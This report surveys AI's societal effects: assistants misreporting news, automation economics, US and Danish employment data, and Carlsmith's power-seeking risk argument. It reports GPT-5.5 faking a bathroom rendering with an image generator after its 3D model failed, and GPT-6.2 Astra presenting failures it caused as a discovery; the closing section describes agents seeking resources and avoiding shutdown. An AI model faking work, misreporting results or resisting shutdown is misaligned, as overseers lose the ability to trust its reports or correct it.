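*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, measured how often AI assistants misreport the news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded about 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. That figure includes sourcing problems, such as crediting a claim to the wrong outlet, so a true answer could still count. Serious sourcing problems affected 31% of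 answers, and major inaccuracies, including invented or outdated details, affected 20%. The 20% is therefore the better estimate of how often the assistants gave false information about the news. Companies have since replaced the mid-2025 versions that were tested.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the percentage of a model's failures on factual questions in which it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know. In November 2026 the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting. In late October it was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

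Astra's 59% hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not answer correctly, not among all its answers. If a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 15 of the other 30, its hallucination rate is 50%. A model that answers only 40 correctly and guesses wrongly on 18 of the other 60 has a lower rate, 30%, but gives more false answers. The measure is useful for judging whether a model declines to answer when it would otherwise be wrong, which matters to a user who can't check the answer.

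Neither test shows how many people believed a false answer or acted on it. Some harm to individuals is well documented. Judges have fined lawyers for citing court cases that a chatbot invented. The effect on voters could go either way. In the Brennan Center's tests, chatbots consistently rejected well-known election conspiracy theories, such as claims of rigged voting machines, so Ahmed found them better at correcting old falsehoods than at spotting new fakes.

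### Why the effect on beliefs is hard to isolate

People don't see misinformation at random. A researcher comparing Texans who watched the fake Talarico videos with those who didn't might mostly be comparing Republicans with Democrats. Viewers would like Talarico less, but many would have disliked him anyway. Surveys can't easily fix this, because someone who mistook a deepfake for a real clip won't report having seen a deepfake.

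The effects may also be too small for ordinary methods to detect. In the worked example in the previous section, a chatbot campaign changed the gap between two candidates by 0.08% of the vote. A typical poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so it would almost certainly miss this change, which could still decide a very close election. Other ads, news stories and economic conditions also affect voters, which makes a small effect harder to isolate.

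Researchers can overcome these problems if a platform lets them randomly assign what users see. Before the 2020 US election, an experiment on Facebook and Instagram removed political ads from some users' feeds for six weeks. Simon and Altay report that it found no effect on turnout, political knowledge or how favourably people viewed the candidates. An equivalent test of AI-generated misinformation would be harder, because the platform would first have to identify which posts were false and which of those came from AI.

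## Why might AI displace workers on a large scale?

Machines have been taking over people's work for more than two centuries without causing permanent mass unemployment. The usual explanation is that automation makes things cheaper, leaving people more money for things that still need human work, and that new kinds of work appear. AI could break this pattern if it learned to do the new work too, for less than people can live on. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about how likely that is, and economists disagree even about how much AI will raise productivity.

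### How automation affects pay and employment

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo model the economy as a list of tasks. Employers give each task to workers or machines, whichever is cheaper. Automation moves some tasks from workers to machines, which reduces workers' share of total income. It also lowers costs, so customers can buy more, and employers need more people for the tasks that machines can't do. Workers' share rises again when new tasks appear that people do better than machines, as web design did in the 1990s.

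Average pay equals output per worker multiplied by workers' share of income, so automation can raise or lower it. Suppose an island has 100 workers and produces $10 million a year, of which 60% goes to the workers, or $60,000 each. Automation then cuts their share to 57%. If output rises by 2%, average pay falls to about $58,100. If output rises by 10%, average pay rises to $62,700. The workers break even if output rises by about 5.3%. New tasks that restored their share to 60% would raise average pay above $60,000 in both cases.

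Employers will cut jobs if they can't cut pay, as in the 2% case if a minimum wage or a union contract keeps pay at $60,000. Employment can also fall for a few years while people retrain or move, even if there are eventually enough new jobs for everyone.

Mediocre automation can be worse for workers than excellent automation. A phone menu that saves a bank 2% on each call may replace as many staff as one that saves 80%, but it leaves customers with hardly any extra money to spend elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such inventions "so-so technologies".

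### Acemoglu's estimate

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) estimates the productivity gain from AI by multiplying the fraction of tasks it affects by the average cost saving per task. This is a version of Hulten's theorem, an economic rule that works well for small changes. If AI cuts the cost of a tenth of the economy by a tenth, overall productivity rises by about 1%.

Acemoglu's figures are about 4.6% for the tasks and about 14.4% for the saving. Over ten years, that gives:

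0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066, or 0.66%

Each input is the product of two numbers. Acemoglu got the 4.6% by multiplying the estimated share of tasks exposed to AI, about 20%, by the share of those tasks he assumed companies could profitably automate within ten years, 23%. The 20% estimate comes from the OpenAI labour market study that the March 2023 letter cited. He got the 14.4%, the saving on a whole task, by multiplying an average labour saving of 27% by labour's share of costs, which is a little over half. The 27% comes from two studies of early language models, one on office writing and one on customer support.

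The 23% looks like the weakest number. It comes from a study of computer vision, software that interprets images, which companies often had to build separately for each use. A general-purpose language model needs much less adaptation, so the share of work that is profitable to automate could be far higher.

A 0.66% gain over a decade is tiny compared with normal American productivity growth, which has averaged about 2% a year since 1947, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* At that rate, AI would add roughly four months' worth of growth. Acemoglu thought even this might be too high, since the early studies tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a blog post on an earlier draft, reports that his estimate fell from 0.71% to less than 0.55% once he allowed for harder tasks, in which success depends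 on context and is difficult to measure. The blogger thought a gain of 0.71 percentage points was plausible every year, about ten times Acemoglu's figure.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. The first row of the table is Acemoglu's, the second removes his assumption about profitability, and the last two use made-up figures for much more capable AI.

| Assumption | Tasks affected | Average saving | Productivity gain over ten years |
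|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's estimate | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| Companies can profitably automate every exposed task | 19.9% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| AI can profitably do half of all tasks | 50% | 14.4% | 7.2% |
| AI does half of all tasks at half the cost | 50% | 50% | 25% |

The scenario in the last row would add about 2.3% a year, more than doubling the usual rate of growth. But Hulten's theorem is unreliable for changes that large, because the gain depends on how much the remaining tasks limit production. If AI did half of all tasks for free, but every product still needed a fixed amount of the other half, output could at most double. People who did the other half would be in great demand, and their pay would probably rise.

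In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to evaluate AI's output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government list of what jobs involve. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60% in mid-2024 to over 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, AI's success rate on most text-based tasks will reach 88% to 97% by 2030. These results make 4.6% look much too low, but they support the second row better than the third, because the study included only tasks that language models can attempt, which leaves out work such as a nurse's rounds or roofing, and counted work of "minimally sufficient" quality as a success.

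Acemoglu's method also leaves out some of the ways AI could raise productivity. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that he dismisses AI's effect on research in a single sentence, even though a modest shift towards research that relies on computing power could double productivity growth. The omission is serious because a new drug or material is worth more than the hours AI saved in finding it.

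None of these percentages is a forecast of job losses, and a low figure can even be bad for workers. If output on the island rose by only 0.66%, a drop in workers' share of income from 60% to below about 59.6% would lower average pay. So someone who doubts AI's productivity gains can still worry about its effect on wages, as Acemoglu does.

### The Remote Labor Index

Mertens and colleagues tested separate tasks, but customers usually pay for finished work. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) measured how often AI agents could complete real freelance projects from start to finish. The 240 past projects, collected mostly from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, included animated advertisements, floor plans, product designs and data analysis. Half had taken a person at least 11.5 hours, and half had cost at least $200. The agents received each project's brief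 and files. Human evaluators then compared the AI's work with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it.

In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Others submitted corrupted files, or an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026. In November, its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 41.3% (Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026)).

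Only part of the rise came from better models. For the July tests, the researchers gave each agent a computer with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second AI agent that criticised its drafts. An employer could do the same, so the higher score is a fair guide to what AI can now do, though a less reliable one to how fast the models themselves improved.

A pass-or-fail score can also make steady progress look sudden. A model whose drawings improve a little every month scores zero until a client would accept one, and may then succeed on many projects within a year. This would explain how scores on the Remote Labor Index could jump even though Mertens and colleagues found that AI was improving gradually across many tasks, and found little evidence of abrupt leaps in a few. Gradual improvement gives workers more warning, but if it is broad, they have fewer safe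 occupations to move into.

Longer jobs are also no safer from automation, since the agents' success rate did not fall on projects that had taken people longer. Current models take minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, yet they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled musician can do quickly.

Employers also have to pay for failed attempts. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 per project. If it spent the full amount every time, each acceptable result would cost about $950 ($150 ÷ 0.158), compared with an average of $633 for the human work. At Fable 5.2's success rate, the same budget would give an acceptable result for about $363. These are upper limits, since most projects finished within the budget and an employer could save money by giving AI only the kinds of project it does well. Still, a model can become much cheaper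 to use just by failing less often.

### Why finishing a project is not the same as replacing a worker

Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required talking to a client or working in a team. Every project in the index came with a complete brief, but in practice a designer may spend the first week finding out that a client who asked for a new logo needs a new website. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, considers Fable 5.2 close to expert level on most intellectual work done at a computer, but points out that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs.

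Someone also has to check the AI's work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace its human evaluators, and the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the humans passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 was supposed to design a bathroom as a 3D model and produce realistic pictures of it. The 3D model was malformed, so GPT-5.5 faked a picture with an image generator. Detecting this required opening and inspecting the 3D file, which AI agents still do badly.

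Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested models on its own employees' work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria for tasks such as designing graphics and planning research. All of their work would still have needed to be revised or discarded. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of other models' answers so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented the failures as a discovery about those models. A manager who trusted that report would have been worse off than with no report. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch tested six models in November, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met its standard for employees.

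But AI can displace workers without replacing any one of them completely. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If enough steps are automated in this way, ten people may be able to do the work of twenty, as at the translation agency described earlier. Freelancers are more exposed than employees because they sell finished projects. A client who accepts an AI-made advertisement doesn't need AI to do everything else the animator can do.

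### Amodei's forecast and Altman's reply

In May 2025 Dario Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and push American unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. With a labour force of about 170 million and an unemployment rate of about 4% at the time, that would mean roughly 10 to 27 million more Americans out of work. Unemployment last reached 10% in 2020, during the pandemic, and has not reached 20% since the Great Depression.

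Displacement could plausibly start with entry-level jobs. A junior analyst spends much of the day on work with a clear brief, such as summarising documents or checking a spreadsheet, while a senior colleague decides what to ask for and whether to trust the answer. Companies can also cut these jobs quietly by hiring fewer graduates. This would later leave fewer people able to supervise such work, since people usually learn to supervise it by doing it.

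The forecast's timing is harder to defend. AI would have to become capable enough, and employers would have to reorganise their work, decide who is liable for mistakes and cut staff faster than those workers found other jobs. Earlier technologies often took decades to spread through the economy. AI may spread faster because companies can start using it through software they already have, but Epoch's test results suggest that many employers would still need people to correct it.

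Sam Altman accepts part of Amodei's case. *AI Leaders Warn of Potential Mass Job Displacement Due to Automation*, an entry in an online monitor run by the OECD, lists news reports from May 2026 in which Altman admits that many current jobs will disappear but plays down fears of mass unemployment. He also accused some companies of "AI washing", or blaming AI for layoffs that had other causes. The entry also notes that research had found no significant effect on unemployment so far, though the employment data need a closer look. Both men expect many jobs to go, but they disagree mainly about whether enough new ones will follow.

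### Could the displacement last?

History supports Altman's position. The economist David Autor and colleagues estimated that about 60% of American workers in 2018 did kinds of work that did not exist in 1940. Few people in 1940 could have predicted jobs in software or solar power, so our inability to name future jobs is only weak evidence that they won't appear.

Acemoglu is less sure that this will happen again. In an interview with MIT, he asked, "Where will the new tasks for humans with generative AI come from?" and said that we don't know yet. In his model with Restrepo, new tasks help workers only if people do them better or more cheaply than machines, and nothing guarantees that they will.

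Mazeika and colleagues explain why AI might differ from earlier automation. When electronic calculators replaced the people whose job was to do sums, those people could learn other work that calculators couldn't do. But if an AI system had the general cognitive skills to do all of today's remote work, it could probably also learn whatever remote work appeared next.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei similarly argues that AI may substitute for human thinking more broadly than any earlier technology and change the economy much faster, so the disruption could be larger and more lasting. He sees "a decent possibility" that lasting job loss is "an intrinsic property of the technology", whatever companies do to avoid it.

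Economists often reply with the principle of comparative advantage, which holds that people can find useful work even if someone else is better at everything. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs one, because she can spend the hours she would have typed on surgery. People might likewise keep some work because AI systems are more valuable when used for other tasks. Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, treats the economic question in his newsletter *Import AI 464* as one of which will expand faster, AI's abilities or this human advantage.

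The principle does not determine how much the remaining work will pay. Suppose an hour of AI time can produce $100 worth of drug research or $20 worth of bookkeeping, and a person can produce $15 worth of bookkeeping in an hour. If AI time is scarce, companies will use it all for drug research, and the person can earn up to $15 an hour keeping books. But if companies can buy as much AI time as they want for $1 an hour, they won't pay the person more than 75 cents an hour, because AI could do the same bookkeeping for that. The person's wage therefore depends on how scarce computing power remains. Shortages of chips and electricity could support wages for years, but companies have a strong incentive to end those shortages.

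If AI makes something cheaper, people may also buy so much more of it that total demand for labour rises. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after a Victorian economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. Amodei thinks AI's pace may overwhelm both this effect and comparative advantage. The extra demand helps workers only while the product needs some human labour. Translators gain nothing if manufacturers order ten times as many translated manuals but AI drafts, checks and delivers them all.

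Some jobs are safer from automation. AI can't yet rewire a house, and many people would prefer a human nurse, priest or football team even if a machine were technically better. These jobs could multiply if AI made customers much richer. However, millions of former office workers would compete for them, which would hold down pay, and many would lack the skills or the desire to do them. An electrician might do well for several years and then face competition from new apprentices and better robots.

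If AI displaced workers lastingly, it would still produce more than they had, so society would not become poor. Amodei thinks such an economy could grow extremely fast while most of the gains went to a few people. He therefore supports wage insurance in the short run and, if demand for labour falls permanently, long-term income support paid for by taxes on companies or capital gains.

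## What do employment data show so far?

AI has not caused mass unemployment in the United States or in Denmark, where economists have looked closely for its effects. American employers seem to be hiring fewer people in their early twenties for jobs that AI could do, and AI is probably part of the reason. Researchers disagree about how big that decline is across the whole economy and how much of it has other causes.

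### The national figures

American unemployment fell by a tenth of a point in November 2026, to 4.0%, even though employers cut 6,000 jobs. Analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Rainey (2026) explains in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the rate fell because some 178,000 people left the labour force. The official count of the unemployed includes only people who are looking for work.

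Over the past year the labour force shrank by a million. Some of those people may have stopped looking for work because of AI, though others retired or left for unrelated reasons. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) puts the number of unemployed at 6.9 million. Counting that entire million as unemployed would raise the unemployment rate to about 4.6%, far below the 10% to 20% that Amodei has forecast.

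Economists read the same report in opposite ways. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics, whom Rainey quotes, called it "awesomely strong", arguing that employers can't add many jobs when nearly everyone who wants one already has one. So hiring can stall from a shortage of workers as well as from a lack of work.

If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, companies would produce as much as before with fewer people, and output per hour would grow much faster than its usual 2% or so a year. A small effect would be hard to see in that figure, because investment and the business cycle also affect output per hour.

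Labour's share of income is another possible sign, because the task model predicts it will fall when machines take over work. But the share had been gradually falling for decades before ChatGPT, and it also falls when profits rise for reasons unrelated to automation. Inflation can reduce it too. Rainey reports that hourly wages grew by 3% in the year to November while prices rose by about 3.7%. If real pay falls while output per hour rises, labour's share falls, whatever the cause.

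### Four studies

To separate AI from everything else, researchers compare groups of workers whom AI should affect differently. Four projects have shaped the debate.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, first published in 2025 and updated in August 2026) uses records from ADP, an American payroll company. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links surveys about chatbot use to Danish government records. The Budget Lab at Yale University tracks how American workers are spread across occupations, and some of its researchers describe this work in *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, published by Brookings. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts* (March 2026) combines records of what people use Claude for with the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey used to calculate the American unemployment rate.

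| Study | Data | Comparison | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month, to June 2026 | Young workers in more and less exposed occupations | Young workers' employment in exposed jobs is 19% lower than if it had kept pace | ADP's clients aren't typical employers, and exposed jobs differ in other ways |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations, to December 2024 | Workers and workplaces with and without chatbots, before and after ChatGPT | No effect on earnings or hours larger than 2% | The records end before AI agents became capable |
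| Yale Budget Lab | Current Population Survey since November 2022 | The pace of change in the occupational mix, now and in earlier periods | Slightly faster change, which began before ChatGPT | Misses changes within an occupation |
| Anthropic | Current Population Survey and Claude usage | The most exposed quarter of workers and the 30% with no exposure | No clear rise in unemployment; slower hiring of the young | Measures the use of only one company's AI |

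### Young workers and everyone else

The 19% in the payroll study is the fall in employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations, relative to the other three-fifths. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, their employment fell by about 11% in the exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. For every 100 young workers each group had at the start, the exposed group had 89 at the end and the other group had 110, and 89 is 19% less than 110. About half of the gap therefore comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. The gap was 15% in July 2025, so it is still widening.

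*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar comparison using the national household survey, and also subtracts the equivalent change for older workers. On this measure, young people's employment in exposed jobs fell by about an eighth in relative terms, although the number of young people in those jobs hardly changed.

The payroll records show no comparable gap for experienced workers. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the most exposed occupations grew by about 10%. Across all ages, employment at the sampled firms rose by 6% overall and by 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

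Those stable totals are consistent with a serious problem for young workers. Fewer than 10% of the workers in the sample are aged 22 to 25, and about 57% of that group started in exposed jobs. The missing jobs therefore amount to at most 0.10 × 0.57 × (1.10 − 0.89), or about 1.2% of the sample's workforce, which could easily go unnoticed in a study of all workers.

The Yale researchers' method is particularly likely to miss it. They calculate what percentage of workers would have to change occupation to restore an earlier mix of occupations. If a law firm stops hiring junior lawyers and keeps more senior ones, the number of lawyers stays the same, so the mix does too. The measure is good at detecting when whole occupations shrink. According to Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025), the researchers found that the mix was changing a little faster than in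 the past, but that this started before generative AI was in wide use. Briefly's *If AI is roiling the job market the data isnt showing it* summarises an update from early 2026, which still found no massive shift and found that people from highly exposed jobs were not staying unemployed for longer.

### Hiring and layoffs

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers in jobs exposed to AI were no more likely to leave or lose them than before. Departures fell everywhere after 2022, at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed. The employment gap opened because employers hired fewer young people.

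This helps to explain why unemployment has barely moved. Anthropic found that since ChatGPT's release, the unemployment rate for exposed workers had risen slightly compared with that of unexposed workers, but the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. Among young workers in exposed occupations, the rate was flat. But the survey classifies unemployed people by their previous job, so it can't assign an occupation to a graduate who has never worked. Someone who can't get hired as a programmer may also take a job in a café or go back to university, and then doesn't count as unemployed.

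Anthropic's researchers also counted how many young people started new jobs. Each month about 2% started one in an unexposed occupation, and that share stayed steady. The share starting one in a highly exposed occupation fell by about half a percentage point. On average since ChatGPT's release, hiring of young people into exposed occupations was 14% lower than in 2022, a drop that is only just statistically significant. Workers over 25 had no such drop.

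By July, newer data still showed no relative rise in unemployment among people whose tasks Claude often automates, though hiring of young people had softened, according to Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics. He didn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained*, contrasts this with Amodei's warnings of mass job losses. The findings call for some care because Anthropic profits from its technology and supplies part of the data, but it's hard to accuse the company of tailoring research that undercuts its own chief executive.

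Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of California unemployment claims that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in jobs exposed to AI. If that holds elsewhere, it would be more alarming than slow hiring, because it would mean employers were replacing people they had already trained.

### Exposure and actual use

Occupational exposure is a guess about what AI could do, and people often don't use AI for things it could do. Anthropic estimated that language models could speed up 94% of the tasks in computing and mathematical occupations, but found that actual use of Claude covered only 33%. For programmers alone, it covered 75%. Studies that define exposure differently will put different occupations in the affected group, and may reach different conclusions about the same labour market.

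Data on how people use Claude also make the payroll study more convincing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues separated occupations where people mostly have Claude do tasks for them from those where they mostly work with it. Young workers' employment fell where automation was common, but not consistently where people used Claude as a collaborator. Experienced workers in the collaborative occupations did slightly better than others. The decline was also sharpest in the states where people use Claude most. A general slump in office work would not obviously produce either pattern.

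The Danish study has the most direct information on chatbot use, because workers said whether they used chatbots and whether their employers encouraged it. Most employers in the exposed occupations had chatbot initiatives, and workers reported benefits and new tasks, such as overseeing AI. Yet earnings and hours didn't change by more than 2%. An earlier version, *Large language models small labor market effects*, reports the same result for heavy users and early-career jobs.

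That last result is hard to reconcile with the American payroll records. The Danish data stop at the end of 2024, but that can't fully explain the difference, because by then the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations was already about 13 percentage points for young Americans. AI may affect workplaces that haven't adopted it, for instance if they put off hiring until they know what the software can do. A comparison between adopters and non-adopters would not show that effect. Danish employers may also have behaved differently from American ones.

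Alternatively, the payroll sample may exaggerate the American effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked their figures against the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and found a gap of only 2.2 points over the same two years, which could be due to chance. The two sources agree closely in professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They differ mostly in education, health and public administration. Changes in how the government weighted the 2024 survey may explain some of the difference, and some young people may have gone to smaller firms that ADP's records under-represent. The evidence for a decline in white-collar industries is therefore fairly strong, but the size of the decline across the whole economy is uncertain.

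### Rival explanations

ChatGPT's effect on employment is hard to isolate because other changes were affecting jobs around the same time. American interest rates started rising in March 2022, eight months before its release, and technology companies were about to cut back after hiring too many people during the pandemic. Remote work had spread, which may make employers less willing to train beginners. Students had also lost months of schooling. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* adds tariffs and some industries' reliance on immigrant workers. All of these affect some occupations more than others, and several affect office jobs most, as AI does.

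Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations on a sample of firms with records going back to 2018. Before adjusting for other differences between occupations, they found that young workers' employment grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth.

| Adjustment | Remaining gap for ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 points |
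| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Remote work | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points, which could be chance |

Interest rates look like a weak explanation, since the industries most sensitive to them, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. Excluding technology firms or computer occupations doesn't remove the gap. The role of remote work is more disputed. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that it accounted for much of the apparent effect of AI, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not reproduce the result in payroll records.

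The adjustment for education matters most, and it's difficult to interpret. If the pandemic left graduates less well prepared, the adjustment correctly removes an effect that has nothing to do with AI. But language models are best at the written-down knowledge that universities teach, so AI may be hurting employment in jobs that need a degree, in which case the adjustment hides part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat 9 and 18 points as the ends of a plausible range and don't claim that AI caused either.

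Overhiring explains only part of the relative decline of exposed occupations. The gap in their favour rose by 13 points early in the pandemic, and that gain was gone by November 2022. The gap then fell to 17 points below its pre-pandemic level, which a simple return to normal would not explain.

Some economists are not convinced that AI explains young graduates' weak job market. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* argues that exposure to AI does not appear to be the cause, and notes that the share of recent graduates in jobs that don't need a degree is lower than in 2017. That is a good reason not to treat this generation's troubles as unprecedented, but the figure covers recent graduates as a group, while the payroll study finds harm in particular occupations.

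### Faster work and finished products

A policy brief from SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford University, describes AI's effect on workers' productivity as mixed but generally positive. But doing one task faster doesn't necessarily increase the number of finished products by as much. This matters most for programmers, whose occupation is the most exposed to AI by Anthropic's measure.

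Suppose a software release takes 100 hours, with 40 spent writing code and 60 spent deciding what to build, reviewing and testing. If AI doubles the speed of writing code, the 40 hours shrink to 20 and the release takes 80 hours. The team can then make only 25% more releases in the same time. Even if writing code took no time, the team could make only about 67% more releases unless AI also sped up the other work.

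The slow steps therefore probably protect some programmers' jobs. If AI starts reviewing and testing code too, those jobs will depend on whether customers want more software, just as the translators' jobs depended on orders for manuals.

### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, reports 75,321 cuts in November, 71% more than in October, and says employers attributed 28% of them to AI. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese article on the same figures, puts the number attributed to AI at 20,992, more than 16 times October's. From January to November, employers attributed 142,393 announced cuts to AI, which was 21% of all cuts and 160% more than in the same months of 2025.

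Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, told reporters that the employers now citing AI "are consumer products makers and insurers, not just technology companies", according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, partly through automation.

These are announcements, and employers may not fully carry out a plan for 2030. Nobody checks the reasons employers give, so some may be the "AI washing" that Altman complained of. Other companies may understate AI's role. Amazon cut more than 30,000 jobs in the months after October 2025, during a big push into AI, but said it was reducing bureaucracy, according to Briefly.

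Even if all 142,393 cuts happened, were caused by AI and left someone out of work, they would amount to less than 0.1% of the American labour force. Cuts attributed to AI rose in 2026, but total announced cuts fell by 41%, mostly because the government cut fewer staff. The count also leaves out jobs that employers never advertise, which appear to account for most of the effect, judging by payroll records. The count is more useful for identifying which industries plan to automate than for measuring displacement.

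### What would large displacement look like?

If AI were displacing workers, unemployment would rise among people from exposed occupations and stay roughly the same among others. Anthropic estimates that its method would detect a difference of about one percentage point. The most exposed quarter of the labour force contains about 43 million people, so roughly 430,000 could lose their jobs before the method detected the change. That is three times the number of job cuts employers have blamed on AI this year.

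A large rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI would be obvious. In the Great Recession of 2007 to 2009, American unemployment doubled from 5% to 10%. A similar doubling for white-collar workers would raise unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers from 3% to 6%. If everyone in the most exposed tenth lost their jobs, unemployment among that quarter of workers would reach 43%, and national unemployment would rise from 4% to 13%.

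High unemployment in office jobs could still come from an ordinary recession, in which companies cut staff because they are selling less. If AI were displacing workers, exposed industries would produce as much or more with fewer people, so output per hour would grow much faster than usual and labour's share of income would fall. Job losses would be greatest at firms that use AI to automate work, and would spread from young applicants to experienced staff. Experienced workers have so far avoided these losses, so a sustained fall in their employment in exposed jobs would be stronger evidence of displacement than a further fall among the young.

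A sudden wave of layoffs would show up within a few months, since the household survey is monthly and payroll records reach researchers in about two months. Gradual displacement could take years to identify. Suppose an occupation employs a million people and 8% of them leave each year. If employers fill only half of those vacancies, the occupation would lose about 115,000 jobs in three years without any layoffs. Many of the people who would have taken those jobs would work elsewhere, perhaps for less money, and never appear in the unemployment figures.

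## How could AI end or permanently disempower humanity?

Researchers can't measure existential catastrophes from AI as they can job losses, so the case for existential risk depends on an argument about what might happen. In the best-known version, AI systems that people can't control take power for themselves. In another, people gradually lose their influence by handing over so much work and so many decisions to AI, without any system seizing power. Estimates of the probability range from almost zero to near certainty. Much of the disagreement is about whether capable AI would seek power against its developers' wishes, and whether people could stop it.

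### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out the takeover argument step by step. Joseph Carlsmith wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder of work on AI risk. The argument is about what he calls APS ("Advanced, Planning, Strategically aware") systems. These systems beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or military strategy. They also make plans to achieve their objectives and understand what they could gain from having power over people.

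The premises describe what might happen by 2070. Each estimate assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Carlsmith's estimate | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look worth using | 40% | 20.8% |
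| Some systems in use do seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The total is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%.

Carlsmith's 40% for the fifth premise applies only if misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas. It is therefore not his estimate of the probability that AI will disempower humanity.

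In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%. In November 2025 he left for Anthropic to help design Claude's character, and wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that AI had a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's future. That estimate has no 2070 deadline, so it isn't directly comparable with the others.

The first two premises look much stronger than they did in 2021. Companies now compete to sell agents that operate computers and complete whole projects, whereas Carlsmith thought they might need only collections of specialised tools that don't plan as a single agent. Setting both premises to 100% and leaving the other four unchanged would raise the total to about 10%, so most of the remaining disagreement is about those four.

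### Would AI systems seek power?

Suppose a company tells an AI agent to maximise sales of its garden furniture over the next ten years. More money and more computers would help, and the agent can't sell anything if someone switches it off. An agent told to cure cancer would have the same reasons to acquire resources and stay switched on. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because very different goals lead to some of the same intermediate steps. This is why Carlsmith thinks misaligned AI would be worse than an ordinary industrial accident such as nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread.

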